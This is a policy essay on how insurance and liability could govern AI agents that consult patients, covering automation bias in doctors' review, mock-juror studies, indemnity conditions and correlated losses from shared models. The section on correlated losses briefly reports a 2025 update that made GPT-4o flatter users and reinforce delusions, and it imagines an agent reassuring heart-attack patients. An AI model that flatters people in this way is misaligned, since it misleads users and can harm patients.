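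The way insurers price malpractice cover may help to explain the weak results. They set premiums largely by specialty and place, and much less by a doctor's own record. If one surgeon's carelessness adds $10,000 a year to the expected claims of an insurer that covers 1,000 surgeons, and the insurer spreads the cost equally, her premium rises by $10. By contrast, the Massachusetts discount was worth about $3,400 a year to an anaesthetist in 1990, and he could get it at once by using a monitor. Insurers can reward a precaution they can see, even when a doctor's claims are too rare to judge her by.

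Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better on hospitals than on individual doctors, because most serious errors have organisational causes and hospitals can change how a whole team works. The same should be true of a clinic that runs an AI agent.

### Cybersecurity

In 2002 California became the first American state to make companies report thefts of personal data. Customers who learned of the thefts sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study that found the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses and only $170,000 to notify the victims. Most early policies covered only data breaches, the one kind of attack for which insurers had some figures.

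By 2012 American officials hoped that cyber insurers could make companies more secure, much as fire insurers had spread the use of sprinklers. That October the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to update their requirements every year as threats changed, far faster than a government could. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve its customers' security.

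They blame the questionnaires, crude pricing and lenient competitors that also threaten to weaken AI insurance. For example, a company can honestly tell its insurer on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. But if the company has switched it on for 990 of its 1,000 accounts and forgotten ten old ones, a hacker who finds one of the ten can still get in with a stolen password.

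Insurers also struggled to learn from the claims they paid, because their lawyers sometimes did not want missing safeguards recorded. Anaesthetists' claims were more useful because reviewers could often tell from the file what had gone wrong and which monitor would have caught it.

Hackers also change their methods when defences improve. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

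Insurers had far more reason to be strict after losses like these. Multi-factor authentication is the best evidence that their demands had some effect. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that insurers' worries in the 2010s, before the surge, helped make it standard. CSIS goes further and says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined corporate security in practice, while Congress debated laws it mostly did not pass.

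Yet CSIS also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never built a good way to verify what customers told them. Both claims can be true, because insurers can more easily make a company buy a safeguard than make sure it stays on. Even a partial safeguard helps. A hacker with the password to one randomly chosen account will fail 99 times in 100 against the company with ten forgotten accounts, though a hacker who can try every account will get in.

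Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks insurers' security requirements prevented. After watching competitors pay ransoms, some companies would have added multi-factor authentication even if insurers hadn't required it. The case against insurers has a similar gap. Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why insurers had little influence, but they don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

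Congress passed a broader law on reporting attacks in 2022, 20 years after California's. Schwarcz and Wolff think that if Congress had acted sooner, we would know much more about which defences work and insurers would be better at their job. They want regulators to require reports of AI incidents now for the same reason.

### Policing

Many American towns and cities buy insurance against claims over what their police officers do. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), the law professor John Rappaport's summary of his own research, reports that these policies often cover punitive damages and even deliberate acts such as assault. Officers have little to lose financially because their employers almost always pay the damages, according to research discussed in Jotwell. Any financial pressure on an officer therefore has to come through the department.

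Rappaport found that insurers do put pressure on police departments. In an interview quoted by Overlawyered (2016), he said one of his first discoveries was a Travelers Insurance pamphlet on how to conduct a strip search. Some insurers train officers or review their use of force. The law professor Joanna Schwartz adds that private companies are relatively free of local politics. A mayor afraid to offend the police union can blame the insurer for an unpopular rule about car chases.

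In *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct*, Rappaport (2016) argues that insurers are best placed to reduce excessive force, where claims are large and the harm is known at once. An insurer that pays for better training may see fewer claims before the city's policy comes up for renewal. He thinks governments might do better to spend their limited resources on other kinds of misconduct, including those where insurance seems more likely to make police careless.

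Wrongful convictions are a harder case for an insurer. Carrier Management (2016) reports Rappaport's suggestion that insurers charge a police force more if it does not record interrogations on video. But an innocent man may spend 15 years in prison before he can prove that detectives forced him to confess. If the city has claims-made cover, whoever insures it when he makes his claim will pay him, so today's insurer gains little from requiring recordings.

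Many police forces are beyond an insurer's influence or give it little information about how well they are run. Susie An, in *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens*, notes that many small departments receive no misconduct claims, so an insurer can't tell a well-run department from a lucky one. Large forces such as Chicago's don't have this kind of insurance.

Rappaport's evidence is qualitative, showing what insurers ask of the police but not how many injuries or deaths this prevents. Insurers hold data that could help to answer that question. *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* (Ouss and Rappaport, 2020) used 23 years of insurance claims because more familiar figures mix up what the police do with how lawyers, judges and juries respond. It examined whether policing had changed, but not whether insurers had caused any change.

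### Which of these does an AI consultation resemble?

The table compares what insurers had to work with in each setting. The last row describes a clinic whose AI agent sees patients alone.

| Setting | What an insurer can check | How soon it learns of harm | Whether customers can avoid a strict insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Whether the doctor uses the monitors | Injury often obvious at once, claim later | Unlikely at Harvard, which owned its insurer; easier elsewhere |
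| Births | Whether the doctor attended training | Sometimes many years | As for anaesthesia |
| Cybersecurity | Mostly what the company says on a form | Quickly for ransomware, perhaps never for a quiet theft | Yes, until losses made all insurers stricter |
| Police force | Training, written policies and reviews of incidents | Quickly for excessive force, very slowly for wrongful convictions | Large cities can do without insurance |
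| AI consultations | Logs, tests and settings, if the clinic shares them | Often months or years | Not easily while few insurers offer cover |

An AI consultation most resembles anaesthesia, because the injuries are rare and severe and doctors often understand how they happen. An insurer that has paid claims for several missed heart attacks can require the agent to refer every patient with chest pain, and can check compliance about as easily as it could check for an oximeter. It also has better records than the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) did, because the agent logs the consultations that went well, which lets the insurer work out how often a mistake happens as well as what it looks like.

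The market for AI cover looks more like cybersecurity than medicine. CRICO could spend years improving anaesthesia because its customers owned it, whereas a new AI insurer has to compete for customers and may be reluctant to ask them for their logs. Clinics may also hesitate to share logs, because a complete record that helps an insurer prevent injuries also helps an injured patient's lawyer. The same conflict kept cyber insurers from learning much from their own claims.

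The comparison with anaesthesia is weakest on the speed of change, because AI agents change faster. An anaesthetist in 1985 could still learn from a claim over a 1980 operation, since patients still needed oxygen and tubes still went into the gullet by mistake. If a developer replaces its model every six months and a claim takes three years to arrive, the agent will be six versions newer when the insurer learns of the mistake. A rule about chest pain would still be useful, but a fix for the way the old model asked its questions might not be.

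Logs make up for some of this. If the clinic has kept a record of the consultation, the insurer can give the patient's words to the new version and see whether it makes the same mistake. Nobody could repeat an operation from 1980 with a different anaesthetist. But even if the new version correctly sends this patient to hospital, it may make mistakes that the old one never did, and the first claims over those could be years away.

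## How could indemnity conditions distort the way AI is supervised?

The most common condition in published terms of cover for medical AI is that a human makes the final decision. An insurer can easily check that a doctor approved each of an agent's drafts, because the software logs each approval, but it can't easily check whether she would have noticed a mistake. If she wouldn't have, the condition keeps the clinic insured without making its patients much safer.

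### How often do doctors catch the mistake?

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

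Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others.

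In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor's decision depended heavily on the sources. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one seemed to support it.

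Some reviewers do much better. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after the AI's advice in only 0.6% of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence, in about 7% of pathologists' cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

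The best result for human checking comes from clinical notes. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard drug name looks wrong on the page, which probably helped. According to the same review, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

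### Better agents, weaker checks

People tend to miss things they rarely see. In one labelling experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when only one item in ten was a target. A good medical agent would make dangerous mistakes in far fewer than one in ten drafts. If it makes one such mistake per 1,000 drafts, a doctor who reads 300 drafts a day will encounter one about every three days.

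A better agent also gives its supervisor less reason to concentrate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an economic analysis in which Bastani and Cachon conclude that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets more accurate.

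*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system through more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's warnings of a blood clot in the lung at first, and 12% by the second year. As with any falling override rate, they may have learned when to trust the AI or simply stopped challenging its warnings.

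Seeing an AI fail doesn't seem to keep people alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, a near miss would do little to protect patients seen an hour later.

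### Ninety-six seconds

Suppose one doctor signs 300 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each decision. If she also telephones ten of the patients for ten minutes each, she has about 79 seconds for each of the other 290. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 380 words in 96 seconds, which is enough for a short note but not for the transcript it is based on.

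In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes a doctor to check an AI's work properly. Google's AMIE system interviewed actors who played patients, then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced doctor reviewed and edited both, then decided whether to send the message. This took about 60% of the time doctors had needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 15 minutes, a check takes nine, and one doctor can do 53 checks in an eight-hour day.

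In simulations summarised by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit a draft note, a pace of about 106 a day. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting AI-drafted messages may take doctors longer than writing their own. A doctor with 96 seconds per draft can't correct many of them.

Some decisions need much less time. A doctor can probably renew a prescription for a mild skin cream safely in ten seconds, so a limit of 53 decisions a day would be far too low for a clinic that does little else.

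### When the doctor makes the answer worse

A second opinion helps only if it adds something. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the human was stronger, the pair beat the human alone by nearly half a standard deviation, but when the AI was stronger, adding the human made the result about half a standard deviation worse.

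Medical studies since then fit this pattern fairly well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors who used a model for rare diseases improved a great deal but still scored below the model.

Vedadi and colleagues' study comes closest to the case of an AI agent whose consultations a doctor signs off. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after the supervising doctors' edits in 60 cases. The edits improved the diagnosis in four cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. The supervisors also reliably removed facts the AI had invented and often added tests or more urgent care, so this comparison does not capture everything they contributed. Google built the system, and its researchers say the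 study probably underestimates clinicians. Still, an insurer that required these edits would have had little evidence that they improved diagnoses.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Real malpractice cases about AI are rare and slow, so researchers have asked members of the public about invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 adults judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one version, the abnormality was a brain bleed.

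| What the mock jurors read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed it; no mention of AI | 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| The AI found it but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors knew what share of the scans it cleared were abnormal, only a third sided with the patient.

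In March 2026 the same group published a follow-up. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty when she had looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when she had looked both before and after it. Her mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions.

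An earlier experiment was about treatment rather than diagnosis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Lawyers had worried that jurors would punish doctors for following unusual advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in 2023 and 2024 and confirmed the main result. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans rated a doctor 5.45 for following standard advice from the AI and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, the ratings for following and rejecting it were almost the same.

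Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors too preferred a colleague who followed standard advice. This matters for countries such as England, where judges, not juries, decide malpractice claims with the help of experts.

These are verdicts on short written stories. The participants heard no cross-examination, and most real cases settle. The follow-up study can't predict what happens in court (AJMC, 2026).

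### Following, overriding and not asking

The experiments give doctors a reason to follow the AI when in doubt. Suppose a radiologist believes that 100 of the AI's warnings are false alarms and is right about 98. If she overrides them all, two patients go home with an undetected brain bleed, and nearly three quarters of mock jurors would side with each of them. If she follows them all, 98 patients have an unnecessary scan and nobody sues. That may be good medicine anyway for a brain bleed, but for a harmless shadow on a lung it may only mean months of worry and follow-up. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that doctors have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

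Doctors also face a weaker pressure to override the AI. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the AI. A doctor who wants to prove that she makes the decisions might therefore change drafts that were fine. An underwriter who treats a low override rate as a warning sign would give her another reason to do so. None of these studies tested this, but the edits to AMIE's diagnoses are a reminder that unnecessary changes can do harm.

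Finally, a doctor might avoid asking the AI at all because jurors judge her more harshly if she ignores its warning, although a good AI system would still protect her overall. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 20 bleeds over her career and every patient sued. At the mock jurors' rates, she would lose about 11 cases. Suppose that with AI she would miss only ten, four of which the AI had flagged. She would then lose six cases, three of the four flagged ones and three of the other six. But once she has ignored a warning, she would be better off if nobody could find it, because her chance of losing that case would fall from nearly 75% to 56%.

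Tools can also avoid giving advice. Medical Protection supported a 2025 white paper which recommends that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations, to reduce the risk to doctors and patients until the law changes. If a tool only lists a patient's risk factors, a lawyer has no advice to quote, but the doctor may miss something the tool could have told her.

### Signing to keep the cover

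A clinic whose cover requires a human decision can cheaply meet this condition by giving one doctor 300 drafts a day to check. The experiments show that such a check would miss many subtle mistakes, but not that indemnity terms cause clinics to check this way. Regulators and hospitals also want a human in charge, as do many companies whose insurers don't require one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working AI systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

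The clearest way insurance itself could distort human checks on AI is by requiring steps that help win lawsuits, whether or not they catch errors. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who looked at the scan twice, so an insurer could save money by requiring a second look even if it never found another bleed. Bernstein and colleagues think looking twice should improve accuracy, because the radiologist forms her own view before she sees the AI's, but they did not test this.

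There is still a good case for requiring the doctor's signature. It gives an injured patient a defendant whom the courts know how to judge. Even a weak check is better than none if the doctor rarely makes things worse. A doctor who would catch a third of an agent's 30 dangerous mistakes a year would protect ten patients. Her corrections also help measure the agent's unknown error rate, provided someone checks whether she or the agent was right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of hospital records in which nearly half of the disagreements between people and AI were human errors. An insurer that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have almost doubled the AI's apparent error rate.

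### Safer care that nobody insures

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors alone would injure 12 patients in every million consultations, doctors who approve an AI agent's drafts would injure nine, and the agent alone would injure eight. If the indemnity policy requires a human to decide, the clinic can insure either of the first two arrangements but not the third, which is the safest.

A clinic could turn down a safer AI agent for lack of cover on some tasks, since the studies found that AI alone sometimes outperforms AI with a doctor. It is an inference that a clinic has actually done this, though a reasonable one for members of Medical Protection, which excludes fully autonomous AI however well it performs.

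But most of these experiments used written cases with known answers. In practice an agent must also cope with patients who leave things out, and a good average can hide a few bizarre mistakes. An insurer with no data on real injuries has good reason to require a human check at first. Doctors can still get much of the benefit of AI under this requirement. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 American doctors, those with AI made better decisions about patients' care than those without it.

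The condition does the most damage if it never changes. Utah's pilots are meant to reduce doctors' review in stages, and an indemnity body could do the same by agreeing in advance what evidence would end the full check. One model for reducing review without abolishing it is Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial, in which an AI score helped decide whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites the trial as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% without reducing the number of cancers found.

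### Missing records

The mock-juror studies show why doctors might want no record of a warning they ignored, but they don't show that doctors delete warnings or that clinics hide incident reports. Those remain inferences, although lawyers for cyber insurers have discouraged similar records after attacks, and one American malpractice insurer advises doctors not to keep the audio recordings that AI uses to write notes. Record-keeping already varies, and *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the patient's images.

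Hiding the record could backfire, because English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor is not negligent merely because she declined to follow a system that does better on average. If courts agree, a doctor who overrode the AI for a sensible reason is better off with a note of that reason than with no record.

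Records can help doctors as a group too. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, and a clinic can work out that rate only if it records the AI's mistakes as well as its successes. An insurer could make full logs and prompt incident reports a condition of cover, and promise not to raise a clinic's premium for reporting a near miss. The promise would matter most to small clinics, which are the least able to absorb a higher premium.

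### Checks that measure effort

Indemnity conditions could end up checking that a clinic has a policy, a training course and a doctor's signature, because insurers can verify these much more easily than they can find out how many mistakes reach patients. Cyber insurers' questionnaires had the same weakness. *Between automation and alienation*, an essay on radiologists' well-being, warns that hospitals may come to judge expertise by speed and by agreement with the algorithm. The claims about medicine are arguments about what could happen, not measurements.

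There is firmer evidence that a check can look better without improving results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, so an insurer's inspector might well have approved the display, but users' final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

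A checklist is still useful for steps that prevent injuries on their own, such as the chest-pain rule, and a new insurer may have nothing else to go on. Insurers could instead measure how well the check works.

### Conditions written on results

An insurer could require a clinic to test its supervisors with planted errors. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, propose this for teaching trainee doctors to review AI-written notes. They note that published studies of these tools measure time saved and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. A clinic could add 200 faulty drafts a year to a doctor's queue, with software that stops them from reaching patients. If she catches 70, her detection rate is 35%, give or take about seven points, and the insurer can ask for smaller batches or a different doctor. The planted drafts would also make errors more common,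 which should help her stay alert.

The insurer could also let her read fewer drafts more carefully. The agent might send her the 60 it rates riskiest out of the day's 300, and she could spend six minutes on each. She would then have two hours left to read a random 12 of the other 240, at ten minutes each. Suppose she catches a third of dangerous drafts when she has 96 seconds and two thirds when she has six minutes. The new arrangement would then catch more dangerous drafts only if the agent sends her more than about half of them. If the agent is bad at recognising its own difficult cases, she should go back to reading everything.

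The random sample checks for dangerous mistakes among the drafts that the agent considered safe. Over 250 working days, she would read 3,000 of them. If she found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 60 a year among all 60,000 such drafts. A sample like this would expose a poor escalation rule within months, but could not prove that a good one was safe. Clinics can manage the work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which doctors assessed 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes and rated each error by the harm it could have caused.

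A third kind of condition sets a reliability target and lets the clinic work out how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 300 decisions a day, that means 118 reviews for the first system and 89 for the second. A clinic with the second system could spend over a minute more on each review, or employ fewer doctors. An insurer that required a signature on all 300 decisions would not reward the clinic for choosing the better system.

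Injuries would be the best outcome to target, but they are too rare and come to light too late. A clinic could instead report how many patients went to hospital within a week of the agent reassuring them about chest pain. That figure would be available within a month or so, and the agent couldn't improve it by writing more persuasive notes. The clinic would need hospitals to share their records, and the count would include patients admitted for something unrelated. The clinic might also look worse than a competitor because its patients were older, so the insurer would have to adjust for age and illness before changing premiums.

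## What happens when losses are too large or too alike to insure?

An insurer can judge every clinic's supervision correctly and still lose heavily if all the clinics use the same AI model. Insurers pool risk by collecting a modest premium from many customers and using the money to pay the few who suffer losses. This works best when the losses are independent. One doctor's mistake doesn't make other doctors careless, but a fault in a model can affect every agent built on it.

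An insurer with 100 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, will pay an average of $1 million a year whether or not the losses are linked. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results spread around the average) is also about $1 million, and the insurer will pay more than $4 million in only about one year in 290. If one fault triggers all the losses together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $100 million, and the standard deviation rises to about $10 million.

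The table shows how this affects the price. It assumes that the insurer must hold enough money to cover its losses in all but the worst year in 200, and that investors supply whatever part of that money premiums don't, in return for 10% a year. It leaves out expenses.

| Cause of the losses | Standard deviation | Money the insurer must hold | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | $1 million | $4 million | $12,700 |
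| Separate faults in three models, each used by a third of customers | $5.7 million | $33 million | $39,400 |
| One fault in one model | $10 million | $100 million | $100,000 |

The expected loss is $10,000 per policy in every row, but few customers would pay $100,000 for a policy. Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem if they all share a fault. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation of total losses falls to a tenth of the expected total, but with a single shared fault it stays at ten times the expected total.

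The middle row is probably closest to today's market. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

### How one fault could reach many clinics

In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. An agent with that tendency would be dangerous for a man who has decided that his tight chest is indigestion, because it might agree with him. Trout and colleagues also describe a flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product built on top of AI models. The flaw could have exposed customer data through every agent on the platform.

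The law can cause correlated losses too. If an English appeal court adopted the broad reading of the non-delegable duty, clinics across the country could owe more for past consultations, even though no agent had changed.

Some features of the market reduce the risk that losses will be too large or too alike to insure. Each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on them keep a second developer's model as a backup. Developers also fix many flaws quickly. But a backup helps more with an outage than with bad advice, because a company switches to it only after somebody notices a problem.

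In medicine, the number of patients with a given condition also limits some of these losses. An agent that mistakes heart attacks for reflux can injure only patients who are having heart attacks. But a fault that doubled the dose of a common drug could injure many more people before anyone stopped it.

For now, insurers control the risk with low coverage limits and exclusions for large failures at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions until insurers can model the risk, and note that insurers need good logs to enforce them. The exclusions would protect insurers but leave a clinic that uses the model uninsured for the mistakes it can do least to prevent.

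### What AI developers have insured

Model developers have little insurance. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. Nobody seems to have published a more recent figure.

OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* adds that the company had discussed insuring itself through a captive insurer. CSIS reports that Anthropic has explored one too.

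A captive adds less protection than its name suggests. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $2 billion lawsuit. The captive pays $500 million, but that was the developer's own money. A captive can pass some of the risk to outside reinsurers, which insure other insurers, but if it doesn't, no outsider has a financial reason to check how safe the developer is. (Captives for AI data centres are also growing fast, as Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, reports, but those concern physical risks.)

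Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). EconoFact says it is unclear how much the company is paying directly.

When Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list even remote risks in these filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects such an incident.

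The same filing shows that Anthropic could pay a great deal without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough for 87 settlements of $1.5 billion. Anthropic has also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so not all of that money is available for claims. Still, a patient who won a negligence claim against a developer of this size would almost certainly get paid.

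### What this leaves with clinics and their doctors

Suppose 500 clinics use the same agent, and an insurer that covers them all expects $20 million of claims a year. An update makes the agent too willing to agree with patients. Before anyone notices, it wrongly reassures 200 people who are having heart attacks, each at a different clinic, and their claims average $400,000. That one update leads to $80 million in claims, four times what the insurer expected for the whole year.

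If the vendor's contract caps its liability to each clinic at one year's fees, or $60,000, the 200 clinics can recover at most $12 million in total. They and their insurer bear the other $68 million, unless patients sue the vendor directly and win.

Limited insurance gives developers one reason to keep these caps. If a developer with $300 million of cover promised $1 million to each of 10,000 business customers, it could owe $10 billion after one bad update. Its policy would pay $30,000 per customer, less than the vendor in this example already offers.

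After the first claims, the doctors' insurer would know that more were coming and might exclude the agent at the next renewal. Under a claims-made policy, that could leave the doctors uninsured for the later claims. Other insurers might also withdraw cover from clinics whose agents had done nothing wrong. Trout and colleagues recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover so abruptly that major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in.

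### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make AI developers carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state requires of car owners. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for this approach, with insurers setting the safety conditions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called for compulsory cover like that for nuclear power.

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. American road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, and Trout and colleagues give insurers some of the credit. But insurers did not found their crash-testing institute until 1959, 32 years after the first mandate, which suggests that compulsory cover does not quickly lead insurers to research safety.

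Car crashes are also mostly independent, so the mandate gave insurers millions of small risks to pool, whereas a mandate for the largest AI developers would give them a few enormous ones. A legislature can order a developer to buy $10 billion of cover, but that is useless if nobody will sell it. Requiring only the $50 million that specialist insurers offer would barely affect a company with $131 billion.

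A modest mandate makes more sense for small companies that sell consultations. They can already buy $25 million of cover, which may be more than everything they own.

For the largest developers, Trout prefers a mandate that covers only catastrophic losses and that they cannot satisfy with a pure captive. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private cover with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.

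### A mutual for the largest developers

Trout hopes that his mandate would lead a few major developers to form the specialised mutual he proposes. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), he and his AIUC colleagues Kvist and Dattani describe how the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer and agree to share losses equally, and one causes $10 billion of damage. Each pays $2 billion, including the four that did nothing wrong. Each therefore has a strong reason to ask how the others test their models. The mutual would also have no rival insurer to copy its research.

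Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The American nuclear insurers whose early estimates of accident risk proved roughly right also employed their own engineers and inspected plants. Another precedent is the mutuals formed by many of the largest American law firms, although these firms compete for clients and could buy commercial cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The same article proposes making AI developers share liability that one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to set up a mutual.

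Five members are too few to spread risk well, however, and a weakness common to all their models could cause losses for all of them at once. Since the members would own the inspector, they might also agree on lenient rules, or on expensive ones that kept other companies out. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals won't volunteer to pay for their accidents, and Trout doesn't expect the mutual to form without government intervention.

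A mutual of this kind would not insure clinics, but clinics would benefit if it made the models safer. Existing medical mutuals are badly placed to cover the same risk because thousands of their members could use the same agent. Even if that agent were safer than a doctor, it could produce more claims at once than a mutual could pay. This is a legitimate reason for Medical Protection to exclude autonomous AI, whether or not it was the mutual's reason.

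### A government backstop

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, though with some strain, if an AI catastrophe costs up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments would have to provide most of the money for anything larger.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover power stations on their own at a price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator now carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators then pay into a second layer. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers. The Act also caps the industry's liability, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for losses above the cap. Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

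Trout and colleagues sketch a similar tower for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool can pay $20 billion and a model failure costs $30 billion, the developer's insurer pays the first $500 million, the pool pays the next $20 billion and taxpayers pay the remaining $9.5 billion.

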